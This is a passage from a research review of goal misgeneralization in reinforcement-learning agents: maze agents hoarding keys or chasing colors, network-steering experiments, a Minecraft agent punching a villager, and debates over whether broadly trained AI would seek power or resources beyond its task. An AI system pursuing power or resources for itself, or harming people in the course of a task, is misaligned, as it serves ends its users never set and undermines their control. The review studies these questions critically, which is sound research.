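Most of each agent's choices fit a single ranking. The scores would not have worked if agents had commonly preferred crosses to rings, rings to pluses and pluses to crosses, because no set of scores fits such a cycle. The figure doesn't show that training history predicts the ranking, because the scores come from the same agent's other choices.

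### Which features mattered most

In the single-stage agents, shape tended to outweigh color. The cross shape had the strongest influence of any feature, and black had the weakest. Black was the color of the maze walls, and agents trained on black goals chose objects by shape.

This pattern had exceptions. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

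The agents trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross. Afterward it valued crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained only on the red cross did not have those preferences. The same pattern held on average when the researchers compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first goal.

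When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

### A model with one value per feature

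Brown and Young also built a model that predicts preferences from the training goals alone. The agents' networks have 4.8 million weights, but the model gives each color and shape a single value and adds the two to get the value of an object. Training on a goal raises the goal's value toward a fixed target, and each feature gets a share of the increase. With enough training, the rule is:

change in a feature's value = the feature's share × (target − the goal's value before training)

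The researchers used the agents' choices to fit the target and the strengths that determine each feature's share of the increase. The fitted target is about 1.43. With the fitted strengths, a red cross's shape gets about 67 percent of the increase and its color gets 33 percent. Training on one feature can also slightly raise or lower the value of others.

The table shows this rule applied to the agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross. For simplicity, all values start at zero, although they start slightly below zero in the fitted model.

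| | After the blue diamond | After both goals | After the red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.82 | 0.75 | −0.07 |
| Diamond | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Red | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Cross | −0.15 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Blue diamond as a whole | 1.43 | 1.30 | −0.12 |
| Red cross as a whole | −0.17 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross has a value of −0.17, so training has to raise it by 1.60. Nearly all of the change is in the values of red and the cross shape. Blue and diamond lose very little, so the old goal's value stays almost as high as the new one's. The model predicts that this agent would choose the red cross over the old goal about 53 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for an agent trained only on the red cross.

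The rule also explains why a shared feature limits how much is learned about a new one. After training on a red diamond, red alone is worth 0.80 and a red cross is already worth 0.60, so training then has to add only 0.83 to the red cross's value. The cross shape ends at 0.36 instead of 0.97, while red rises to 1.07. Brown and Young compare their model to a classic theory of animal conditioning, which also predicts that a signal an animal has already learned can block it from learning a new one.

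Across all 298 agents, the model correctly identified the preferred object in 79 to 88 percent of pairs that weren't near-ties, depending on how the researchers treated episodes where the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last goal was correct for 72 to 77 percent. The researchers fitted and scored the models on the same agents, but when they held out a quarter of the training histories, the full model's error hardly increased. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well as the full model, so order explains little of the overall variation, though it can matter a lot for individual agents.

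Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can reverse a preference, so the averages over many histories are more reliable than the examples of single agents. All the agents used the same kind of network and the same training algorithm, PPO.

### Items that have lost their purpose

An agent could keep pursuing an item that has become useless if its earlier goals persist. After the second stage, the blue diamond no longer gave a reward, but the agent was still attracted to its features. Keys differ from the diamond, though, because the diamond itself gave a reward in the first stage and was never a means of getting one.

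The old preference also didn't reduce the agent's reward during the second stage. In training without distractors, each maze contained only the new goal, so the agent never lost time by going to a blue diamond. Agents trained only on key-poor levels likewise never lose reward by preferring to collect more keys than they need. Brown and Young's result shows that a preference can survive when training doesn't penalize it, but not how long it would last if acting on it reduced the agent's reward. In the keys game, the hoarding largely disappeared when about a tenth of the training levels penalized it.

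A master's thesis project at the University of Cape Town ran a test closer to the case of useless keys. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, an online summary of the thesis, describes an agent trained on the original Heist game. In levels with all three keys, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The test maze had four arms, each with a key or the gem in it, and no locks, so the agent could go straight to the gem. It went to the blue key first about 93 percent of the time.

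The maze had no locks, so every key was surplus, yet the agent went out of its way for one. An agent that pursued keys only when there was something to open would have gone to the gem. But in training the blue key always came first when present, so the agent could have learned a fixed sequence without valuing keys in general. If it had been equally attracted to all keys, it would have divided its first trips among the three colors. Most of the thesis's results also come from a single saved version of one network, so this result needs to be repeated with other agents.

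### Why color wins in some tests and shape in others

The yellow-line agents seemed to choose by color, while most of Brown and Young's agents chose by shape. Image resolution probably explains part of the difference. In the 2022 mazes, a whole object might be one to four pixels. Brown and Young drew each maze square at 16 by 16 pixels and didn't shrink the image, so their agents had far more information about shape.

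Picture size can't be the only reason, because most agents also chose the yellow gem over the red line in the 5-by-5 mazes, where both shapes were visible. The yellow gem appeared in both channels that had shown the training object, while the red line fully matched it in only one. Brown and Young's red, blue and green objects each used a single channel, so none of them had this advantage.

The result also depends on which colors and shapes the researchers chose. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the cross, ring and plus are stronger features than red or blue, but the diamond is weaker than both. If they had used only red and blue diamonds and one other weak shape, they might have concluded that agents usually choose by color. They didn't test a line or a gem, so their results don't predict what the yellow-line agent should have done.

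Training can also create a bias. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, an agent that learned only color words developed a strong color bias, as did one that learned eight color words and eight shape words. The paper contrasts this with the shape bias of similar networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) found that simple networks can acquire a shape bias from fairly few categories and examples.

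Brown and Young say their result agrees with earlier findings of a shape bias in convolutional networks. But those networks learned to name pictures, while Brown and Young's agents started from random weights and learned only to reach objects, so the two results could have different causes. No study has used the same objects, picture size and training for both kinds of test, so we can't say in general whether maze agents prefer color or shape.

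### Why "key" may be too abstract

In the list of four levels of attachment, an item type such as "key" is only one step more general than an appearance, but saying that an agent pursues keys may still overstate what it has learned. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents all seemed to pursue yellow lines in training, but some were apparently pursuing whatever was bright in the green channel, which isn't a type of item or a color or shape that a person would name.

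Brown and Young's agents didn't treat their goal as a single type either. The agent trained on a red cross was attracted to crosses in general, whereas an agent that pursued red crosses as a single type would have had no reason to pursue a blue one. Adding a value for color to a value for shape predicted most choices fairly well. Giving every object its own value for each agent reduced the smallest possible error from about 0.125 to 0.092, so particular combinations of color and shape may matter too. Some of that improvement is expected, though, because this version has more than twice as many numbers to fit.

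The same could be true of keys. The 2022 agent may have pursued a patch of color or a bright spot in one channel, which would fit its occasional attempts to reach the icons in its inventory. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' rebuilt game, an agent that responds to any mark in the grid that shows keys on the floor behaves exactly like one that has learned what a key is.

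## What the inside of trained networks shows

An agent that walks to a key might be responding to the key's color, to the fact that it's a key, or to a chest that still needs one. In ordinary levels, the walk looks the same in all three cases, but the network's internal activity could differ. If part of the network responded whenever anything key-colored was in view, including the inventory icons, it would be responding to appearance. If it responded to keys of every color but not to gems, it would be responding to a kind of object. If it stopped responding once the agent held enough keys for the remaining chests, it would be responding to whether the agent still needed keys.

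A convolutional network turns the picture into stacks of number grids called channels. Each number is an activation, which measures how strongly a pattern appears in one part of the picture. To find out whether a channel matters, researchers can set its activations to zero, let the network finish its calculation, and see whether the agent acts differently. This is called ablation. They can also insert other values, such as activations recorded in a different maze.

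Nobody appears to have published a study of the internals of the keys-and-chests network. The closest evidence comes from agents that look for cheese, open colored locks or chop trees.

### A mouse that sometimes goes for the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. In training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5-by-5 squares of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

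The researchers collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner fork at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. It did so more often when the cheese was near the corner and when the cheese was close to the fork, both in walking distance and in a straight line. Predictions based on these three distances were right 82.4 percent of the time.

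Straight-line distance shouldn't matter to an agent that only maximizes discounted reward, since cheese just behind a wall may be thirty steps away by the shortest path. Its influence suggests that the mouse responds partly to how near the cheese looks. But when the researchers checked 13 of the networks from the 2022 experiments, the effect of straight-line distance disappeared in three and reversed in one, while the effect of walking distance had the same direction in all 13.

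### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues found that the high values in 11 of these channels moved with the cheese. A longer online account of the project, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), reports that setting one of the 11, channel 55, to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less likely to seek the cheese and had no other visible effect.

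To find out what information the 11 channels carry, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 percent. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information, because otherwise the second figure would be close to zero.

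The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

This control was far from complete. Mini and colleagues measured it as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest route to a target. Averaged over all the squares of 13-by-13 mazes, the result was 0.647 when they changed one activation and 0.695 when they changed one in each of the 11 channels. A mouse with a 0.647 probability of making each move correctly would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 1.3 percent of the time, or 2.6 percent at 0.695. It could still arrive after a few wrong turns. Targets far from the route to the top right were harder to reach.

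Real cheese at the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit did, so other parts of the network must also help the mouse find cheese.

### Knowing where the cheese is and wanting it

Turner and colleagues thought channel 55 might be part of the circuits behind the agent's "cheese-seeking motivations." A commenter asked why the channel wasn't just the agent's belief about where the cheese was. Someone replied that "motivation" here means whatever part of the calculation attracts the agent to a location that tracks the cheese, so changing that location is part of changing the motivation.

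Under this definition, channel 55 belongs to a motivation. But the definition also covers an agent that seeks cheese only as a means to something else, so we can't use it to determine whether the agent values cheese for its own sake.

Another of the project's experiments supports the commenter's interpretation. The researchers recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese, while adding it had almost no effect.

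Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more often, as it should have if the vector represented how much the agent values cheese. There was room for an increase, because the mouse ignored the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes with a fork. If the vector represents "there is cheese here," adding it would only repeat what the network had already detected. Subtracting the vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. In a few mazes, subtracting the vector had a different effect from removing the cheese, so the subtraction must do more than hide the cheese.

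In layers closer to the output, the network turns information about the cheese into information about which way to move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) describes a channel in the last convolutional layer whose activations have a large sum when the path to the cheese leads up. In the examples given, the sum was above 35 for paths leading up and at most about 10 for the others. Such a channel could push the mouse upward whether the mouse valued the cheese for its own sake or only as a means to something else.

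Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the attraction to the corner doesn't depend on cheese. In a maze with no cheese, their network, also from the 2022 experiments, moved up with a probability of over 80 percent. When they placed the mouse in the top-right corner and the cheese at the bottom left, the mouse had less than a 10 percent chance of moving left, toward the cheese. These results come from single mazes, but they agree with the larger sample. Trim and Grayston also found no channel in the early layers that responded only to the cheese, even though the cheese was the only source of reward.

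### Blue, green and red keys

The University of Cape Town thesis project, whose agent went to a blue key in a maze without locks, also examined the agent's network. In the original Heist game, each key opens only the lock of its own color, so the agent must tell the keys apart. The network had five convolutional layers and trained for about 800 million steps.

In one experiment, the agent walked through a T-shaped maze, and at each step the network received four versions of the image that differed only in whether the object at the end of one arm was a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different average levels. As the agent walked, the averages for different objects rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

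These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared code than they seem. The walls and the agent's position were the same in all four versions, and each average covered the whole picture, so the averages would probably have been correlated even if the network handled the four objects quite differently.

The thesis did not identify anything that represents "key" across colors. The shared channels respond to the gem as well, and no reported channel responded to all three keys but not to the gem. In the first layer, however, some channels are specific to one object. Five detected blue keys with over 90 percent accuracy, five detected red keys and three detected the gem.

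The network may not have needed a general category for keys, because a blue key can't replace a red one. A direct test would be to train a simple classifier on the network's activations to distinguish blue and green keys from the gem, then check whether it also classifies a red key as a key. The thesis instead used classifiers to identify the agent's next target. They were up to 99.3 percent accurate, but this doesn't mean that the network represents what each key is for. The blue key is always the next target when it's present, so a classifier only needs information about which objects are left.

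### How the Heist agent picks its next target

The thesis explains the agent's choice of target by negative activations. Strongly negative values covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When it collected an object, the values around that object rose to near zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. The thesis suggests that negative values hold back later targets until the agent has dealt with earlier ones.

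To test this, the thesis returned to the four-armed maze without locks and set the activations for three arms to zero. The agent went to the fourth arm every time, whichever objects the other three contained, and changing just 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. These channels therefore seem to mark places to visit rather than types of object. But setting the activations to zero could also have erased other information about those arms, much as subtracting the cheese vector often hid the cheese. The agent may have avoided the arms because the later layers received no sign of anything there.

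In the thesis, adding the same number to every activation in a layer also changed the agent's target. Adding 4.8 in the fourth convolutional layer made the agent go to the green key instead of its usual blue one in 94 percent of trials. Activations normally rise as the agent collects objects, so the addition may imitate the stage of the game when the blue key is gone and the green key is next.

That explanation doesn't fit every result. Subtracting 5.8 sent the agent to the red key 52 percent of the time, and the thesis has no firm explanation for this. The agent was also hard to redirect to the gem, which worked 3 percent of the time in the fourth layer and 50 percent in the first. The thesis's online summary gives percentages but not the number of trials.

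None of this shows how the network represents a key that is still in the maze but has nothing to open, like those in the maze without locks. The rise in activations after a pickup concerns a key that is no longer in the maze. One could test whether the network represents a key as useless by comparing its activations around a blue key in two mazes that differ only in whether the blue lock is present. The summary reports no such comparison.

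### A villager under the leaves

In the video game Minecraft, players chop trees for logs, which they need to make tools. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters. VPT learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing and was then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. It usually starts by going to the nearest tree and chopping four logs.

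The researchers replaced a tree's trunk with a villager in brown clothes and used invisible barriers to keep him under the leaves. In roughly 30 percent of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. After one attack, it opened its inventory, which was empty, as it normally does after chopping a tree. This suggests that a brown shape under green leaves triggered the whole routine for gathering wood.

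Changing the network's activations could also start or stop the punching. Jucys and colleagues recorded one layer's activations when VPT stood in front of a tree and when it stood in an empty field. Adding three times the difference to the layer made VPT keep punching the air with no tree nearby, and subtracting it stopped VPT from punching a tree right in front of it. Activity associated with seeing a tree can therefore trigger the gathering action when there is no wood to gather. But the two scenes also differ in other ways, such as whether something solid is close by, and VPT lost other abilities when the researchers added the difference.

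The researchers also tried ablation on a 300-frame recording of an attack on the villager. For each frame, they set 8,192 outputs to zero, one at a time, from the parts of the network that combine information from recent frames. Removing a single output had much effect only when VPT's probability of attacking was not already close to 0 or 1.

It isn't clear how well the network distinguished the villager from a tree. A visualization of one of the image layers showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree around him. But in a preliminary trial, the researchers blocked every attack to which VPT gave a probability below 99 percent, and VPT left the villager alone and chopped a real tree, though it later got stuck while digging. VPT's attack probability is often above 99.99 percent when a real tree is right in front of it. The network's output may therefore have reflected some difference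 between the two.

Jucys and colleagues call the attacks goal misgeneralization, but VPT might still have been pursuing wood and mistaken the villager for a source of it, just as the key-collecting agent might have mistaken inventory icons for keys. The error would then be in VPT's recognition rather than its goal. The researchers tested only one trained version of VPT and had to hold the villager still because free villagers ran away.

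Another of their tests is closer to the problem of surplus keys. They gave VPT enough logs for a crafting table at the start of each episode. On the first try, it dropped the logs and went off to chop more trees. That looks like over-collection, but it didn't happen again for over 500 episodes. In most of the other episodes, VPT used the logs it had and went on with its task. Whether it gathered more therefore usually depended on what it already held, even though the sight of a tree could trigger gathering. Logs also differ from keys in that VPT seems to have earned a small reward for chopping trees in training.

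### Why a channel for keys wouldn't settle the question

An agent that values keys for their own sake and an agent that values only chests would both need to detect keys, because opening a chest requires one. If a channel in the keys-and-chests network activated at every key on the floor, it could therefore belong to either agent, and ablating it would make either one worse at collecting keys. Whether the agent values keys for their own sake depends on what later layers do with the channel's output.

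The table shows two invented networks with the same key channel. In the first, later layers stop using the channel once the agent holds enough keys for the remaining chests, while in the second they always use it. The last two columns show how strongly the agent is attracted to a key on the floor.

| Keys held | Chests left | Key channel | Attraction in first network | Attraction in second network |
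|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Training with scarce keys includes only situations like the first two rows, where the networks behave identically. They differ in the third row, but in the attraction rather than the key channel. Even the second network doesn't necessarily value keys for their own sake. It could have learned that a key usually leads to a chest and have no way to detect the exceptions.

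Part of a network can also respond to an object without controlling how the agent acts toward it. In the CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, the critic's value estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, but the actor went straight through the wall when it could.

Researchers could look for the difference between the two networks by changing only the information about chests. They could record the activations that track chests in a maze with many chests, then insert them into the network when the agent is in a maze where it already has enough keys. If the agent became more attracted to the spare keys, its pursuit of them would depend on whether they seemed useful. The methods used on the cheese network should carry over because, according to Turner and colleagues, Langosco and colleagues used the same architecture for all their games.

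Another approach is to change the reward for an object without changing its appearance. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes training that alternates between giving a high reward for a purple key and for a blue one. Parts of the network that only detect the purple key should respond to it in both phases, while the response of parts that reflect its value should change with the reward. But the agent gets reward for taking the keys themselves, and the episode ends when it takes one, so the experiment can't show how a network represents a key that is only useful for getting something else.

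The difference between means and ends might be easier to see in an agent that plans. *Searching for Goals* cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues and by Bush and colleagues on an agent whose network plans by bidirectional search, working forward from the present situation and backward from the goal. If a key-collecting agent planned this way, researchers could check whether its plans ever included collecting a key without then opening a chest.

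## What would separate collecting keys from seeking resources in general

Researchers can also narrow down what an agent pursues without looking inside its network, by putting unfamiliar items in the maze and seeing which ones the agent goes out of its way to get. They could use three items from the earlier table: the key-colored gem that opens nothing, the crowbar that opens chests, and the battery, which the agent can now store and later use for extra moves. In a fourth test, the agent already has enough keys for the remaining chests and must choose between a spare key and a battery at the same distance.

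The table shows what an agent would do at each level of attachment if it could tell what every item does.

| Test | Appearance | Item type | Functional role | General resource | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-colored gem | Fetches it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Only by accident, through the 2022 inventory icons |
| Crowbar | Leaves it | Leaves it | Fetches it | Fetches it | Apparently not |
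| Battery | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Fetches it | Apparently not |
| Spare key or battery | Key or neither | Key or neither | Key or neither | Battery or either | Apparently not |

The answers in the last row depend on whether the agent has learned to stop collecting keys when it has enough. If it hasn't, it won't leave the spare key, and an agent that seeks useful items in general would have no reason to prefer the battery. The choice also shows how strongly the agent seeks each item, since it might fetch a battery when nothing else is around but choose a key it can't use when both are available.

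No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained an agent to collect one item and then tested it on a new item that the agent could store and use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the number of keys but not the kinds of item. The closest recent experiment, by Brown and Young, tested agents on a new color and two new shapes. Agents whose training goals had included more distinct colors and shapes went on to pursue more kinds of object. But those objects were not tools, so the agents could have pursued them because they resembled earlier goals, without having any concept of usefulness.

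### One kind of item gives no reason to generalize

When keys are the only resource in training, an agent that values keys earns the same reward as one that values resources in general, so the reward does not favor forming a concept that would also cover crowbars or batteries.

Shah and colleagues' shield agents had the same limitation. An online post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, lists three goals that might have worked about equally well in their training: collect shields and apples, collect apples but shields only while there are monsters, or collect exactly five shields and then apples. All three are about shields, but "collect whatever gives protection" would have worked too, and the agents never came across a helmet that could have revealed the difference.

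The post suggests that training tends to find the goal that takes the fewest parameters to specify. For example, if networks had only three parameters, those pursuing a goal that fixes the value of one parameter would form a surface in the space of all possible networks. If the goal fixed two, they would form only a line, which training is less likely to hit. This was an untested guess, and a commenter thought the order in which an agent learns things might matter more.

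If the guess is right, a maze agent should learn a narrow goal, because going to a particular color takes little more than a color detector, while going to whatever opens chests also requires some way of working out what an item does.

Training can still produce a more complicated goal when the simple one earns less reward. The post describes another agent from Shah and colleagues' experiments, which earned reward for chopping trees in a grid where trees grew back faster if more of them were left. At first the agent chopped every tree it could, but later in training it chopped only when more than six remained. An agent that trains with scarce keys doesn't go through a similar change, because a narrow interest in keys never reduces its reward. If such an agent walked past a battery, this would confirm only that practice with one item doesn't create a wider interest, which there was already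 little reason to doubt.

### An agent without memory can't learn what a new item does

The crowbar and battery tests have a second problem with agents like those of Langosco and colleagues. These agents have no memory, and the researchers stop updating the network before the test, so opening a chest with one crowbar doesn't change how the network responds to the next crowbar.

The agent would therefore ignore crowbars even if it pursued anything it knew to open chests. An agent that pursued objects because they looked like keys would also ignore crowbars, so the test could not rule out an interest in whatever opens chests or in resources generally.

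The test would again fail to separate the levels if designers made each item's use visible. Suppose they printed a small chest on everything that opens chests, both in training and in the test. An agent without memory could then learn to go to any item with that picture, but this would be an attachment to how the items look.

An agent with memory also needs training that rewards it for finding out what an item does and remembering it. If keys open chests in every training maze, the agent gains nothing by recording what an item did.

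### A design that avoids both problems

An experimenter could draw items from a pool of 40 symbols and reassign their roles in every training episode. In one maze, a blue star might open chests, a green ring give 20 extra moves and a white cross do nothing. In the next, the ring might open chests and the star do nothing. Since the agent couldn't tell a symbol's role from its look, it would have to try an item and remember the result until the end of the episode. Useful items would stay scarce throughout training, as keys did, so that gathering all of them would be the right strategy.

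*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes a world that similarly separates appearance from function. It contains four flavors of bean, whose colors differ from region to region while their effects stay the same. Some beans restore one of two internal resources, and the agent incurs a penalty when either resource falls below zero. Each resource also has an upper limit, and a restorative bean that the agent eats at the limit disappears without adding anything. Such a bean is much like a surplus key, so this world could also be used to test for over-collection. But the agent can't carry beans, so an experimenter interested in hoarding would have to add an inventory.

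The test would include symbols that the agent has never seen, some of them with familiar functions. If the agent tries a new symbol, sees it open a chest and then makes detours to collect more, it is pursuing the symbol for its function rather than its appearance. To test for an interest in resources in general, the function must also be new. For example, each new item could be a rope that gets the agent across one pit, in a game whose training levels had neither ropes nor pits.

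Exploration is another possible explanation, because this kind of training would teach an agent to pick up any unfamiliar item once to see what it does. The experimenter should therefore count only the trips the agent makes after it has seen the item's effect.

The agent might also ignore ropes because it doesn't understand them. To check this, the experimenter could place the only chests behind pits. An agent that crosses one pit and then fetches a second rope for the next one apparently understands what ropes do. The experimenter could then supply six ropes for two pits. If the agent made detours for the spare ropes, its over-collection would have carried over to a kind of item it had never collected in training. If it fetched two and left the rest, it would have a general ability to use tools without a general habit of hoarding them.

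A positive result would still leave one narrower explanation, that the agent is following the rule "get more of whatever came before a reward," which requires no idea of future options. An experiment could test this with an item that has visibly extended what the agent can do but has not yet led to any reward. For example, a battery could add to a counter of remaining moves early in an episode, before the agent has opened a chest. If the agent then looked for more batteries, it would not be following that rule.

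A second group of agents, with the same memory but trained only with keys, would show how much the variety of items contributed. Both groups would need many training runs, because the random seed alone could reverse an agent's preference in the tests of color and shape.

### When a key stops being a resource

The tests need a definition of a general resource that does not depend on one game. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, provide one way to get it. They define an agent's power in a situation as its average ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there:

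power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is the reward a goal gives for being in s, and V*(s) is the highest return the agent could get starting from s under that goal. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step. A general resource can then be defined as anything that raises an agent's power.

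In Turner and colleagues' illustration, each goal assigns every state a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With n such options, the average of the largest draw is n/(n + 1).

The same calculation works for a maze with two closed chests, A and B, and no keys left on the floor. Suppose that rewards depend only on which chests end up open, with a random reward for each final outcome, and that γ is so close to 1 that time spent walking barely reduces the reward.

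| Keys the agent holds | Outcomes it can bring about | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both closed | 1/2 |
| 1 | Both closed, only A open, only B open | 3/4 |
| 2 | The same three, or both open | 4/5 |
| 3 | The same four | 4/5 |

The first key adds 0.25 to the agent's power and the second adds 0.05, but the third adds nothing. Once both chests are open, the outcome is settled, and the agent's power is 1/2 however many keys it holds. An agent that accurately pursued power in this sense would not go out of its way for a spare key.

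This result depends on the range of goals, and Turner and colleagues point out that their measure is sensitive to that range. If some goals rewarded carrying keys, a spare key could add to the average. Taking a key could even reduce the agent's power if no chests remain, one key lies on the floor, and having it and not having it each get a separate random reward. An agent beside the key can still take it or leave it, so its power is 2/3. Once it has taken the key, it can't put it down, so its power falls to 1/2.

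Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. This theorem doesn't explain why agents hoard surplus keys, because it concerns optimal policies, and an optimal policy for opening chests would not detour to collect them.

Power also can't rank every pair of options an agent might face. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves this for power and for every other goal that is useful for a wide range of ends. A key that still has a chest to open is more useful for some goals, and a battery is more useful for others, such as reaching a distant corner. Choosing the key would therefore be weak evidence about whether an agent pursued resources in general. A spare key avoids this problem as long as no goal rewards holding it, because it is then useless for every goal.

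### Why broad training might create a general interest in resources

The agents in the maze experiments trained on one task with one useful item. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) instead imagine a large network that first learns to predict data such as text and is then trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback on a wide range of computer-based tasks. They expect that, other things being equal, such a system is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward.

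Training on more tasks would remove many accidental correlations, which could weaken a narrow proxy such as collecting keys. But it could also strengthen a general proxy such as seeking resources. Ngo and colleagues argue that many real-world tasks require resources of some kind, so training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring them. As an invented example, if keys were useful in 3 tasks out of 100, a system that always went after them would usually gain nothing. If money, tools or computing time helped in 60 of those tasks, a general interest in resources would be useful 20 times as often as an interest in keys.

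Ngo and colleagues suggest that a system could learn a goal together with narrow exceptions for the relatively few cases where pursuing it doesn't lead to reward. A system might then stop collecting in the kinds of situation where training had penalized it for collecting too much, and keep collecting elsewhere.

This argument still needs a reason why the system would learn one general goal rather than 60 separate habits, such as saving money in one task and requesting more computing time in another. Ngo and colleagues offer simplicity as a possible reason. "Follow instructions" may be easier for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English," because it has fewer restrictions. They cite InstructGPT, a language model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French.

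For a maze agent, simplicity seemed to favor the narrow goal, probably because the agent starts from random weights and has to learn every concept from pixels, which makes an object's color easier to learn than its function. A language model has already been trained on text about money, tools and fuel, and about what people do with them. It may therefore already have a concept of a resource that further training can attach to a goal.

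Ngo and colleagues' definition of a goal doesn't separate means from ends, but they say that a strict reading would require a system to pursue a goal even when that goal isn't useful for anything else. Offering a system items it can no longer use would test this directly.

Turner, the lead author of the paper on power, makes a related argument in an online post under the name turntrout. He expects people to set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably. Many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, so he argues that training will reinforce whatever parts of the network produced that behavior. He sees "a decent chance" that those parts will then lead the AI to seek power for itself, beyond what the user's task needs.

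The commenter gwern doubted that this adds anything to the ordinary claim that power is useful. In gwern's view, an agent that saves some money or buys a little extra computing time without a specific plan is sensible, like someone who buys insurance. Every agent also has to stop reasoning about purposes at some point and act. For example, a muscle contracts when it gets the signal, even though the movement is still a means to something else.

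A spare key is reasonable insurance if more chests might appear. In the keys-and-chests game, no more chests can appear and each detour for a key takes time, so an agent that understands the game has no reason to collect spares as a precaution. A test of whether an agent pursues resources for their own sake should therefore use a game like this one, and training should give the agent enough experience to learn that no more chests will appear. Otherwise, an agent that collects too many keys may only be cautious.

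### What the maze results can add to this argument

Thorstad (2026) gives the most direct reply in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, where he separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI systems would seize power on a catastrophic scale, one would have to show that nothing else they value would stop them.

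Thorstad accepts that a simple key-collecting agent may come to value keys for themselves, but he thinks a system trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make this mistake. He writes that any current language model can explain why it would be wrong to collect keys and ignore chests. GPT-4o rejected the strategy as counterproductive when he asked about it.

His description makes the maze result sound more extreme than it was, since Langosco and colleagues' agent didn't ignore chests altogether. A model's answer in a conversation is also weak evidence of what it would do in a task. In Arghal and colleagues' text mazes, a language model sometimes fetched a key when there was no door to open, though it usually didn't. Ngo and colleagues object more generally that a system may understand what its developers want without adopting it as a goal. Training selects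 for low loss and for the solutions easiest for the network, not for goals that the system has thought over and endorsed.

But Thorstad is right that the results from simple agents give the argument little support. An agent trained only with keys would hoard keys whether or not broad training produces a general interest in resources. The observed behavior is about equally likely in both cases, so it neither supports nor refutes the claim about broadly trained systems. Ngo and colleagues use the keys experiment to explain what goal misgeneralization is, and base their prediction about resources on the range of tasks in training rather than on this experiment.

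Resource gathering by language-model agents is separate evidence with its own limits. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), for example, found that these agents' behavior varied with how useful an instrumental action was, but the benchmark does not reveal their underlying goals.

### Whether "drive" is the right word

People sometimes call a tendency to gather resources a drive. According to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), Omohundro used this word in 2008 for self-protection in goal-directed systems, and Bostrom called self-preservation a convergent instrumental value in 2012. Both terms refer to things that help a system achieve its other goals. A surplus key doesn't help the agent achieve anything its training rewarded, so over-collection is a poor example of a drive in Omohundro's sense.

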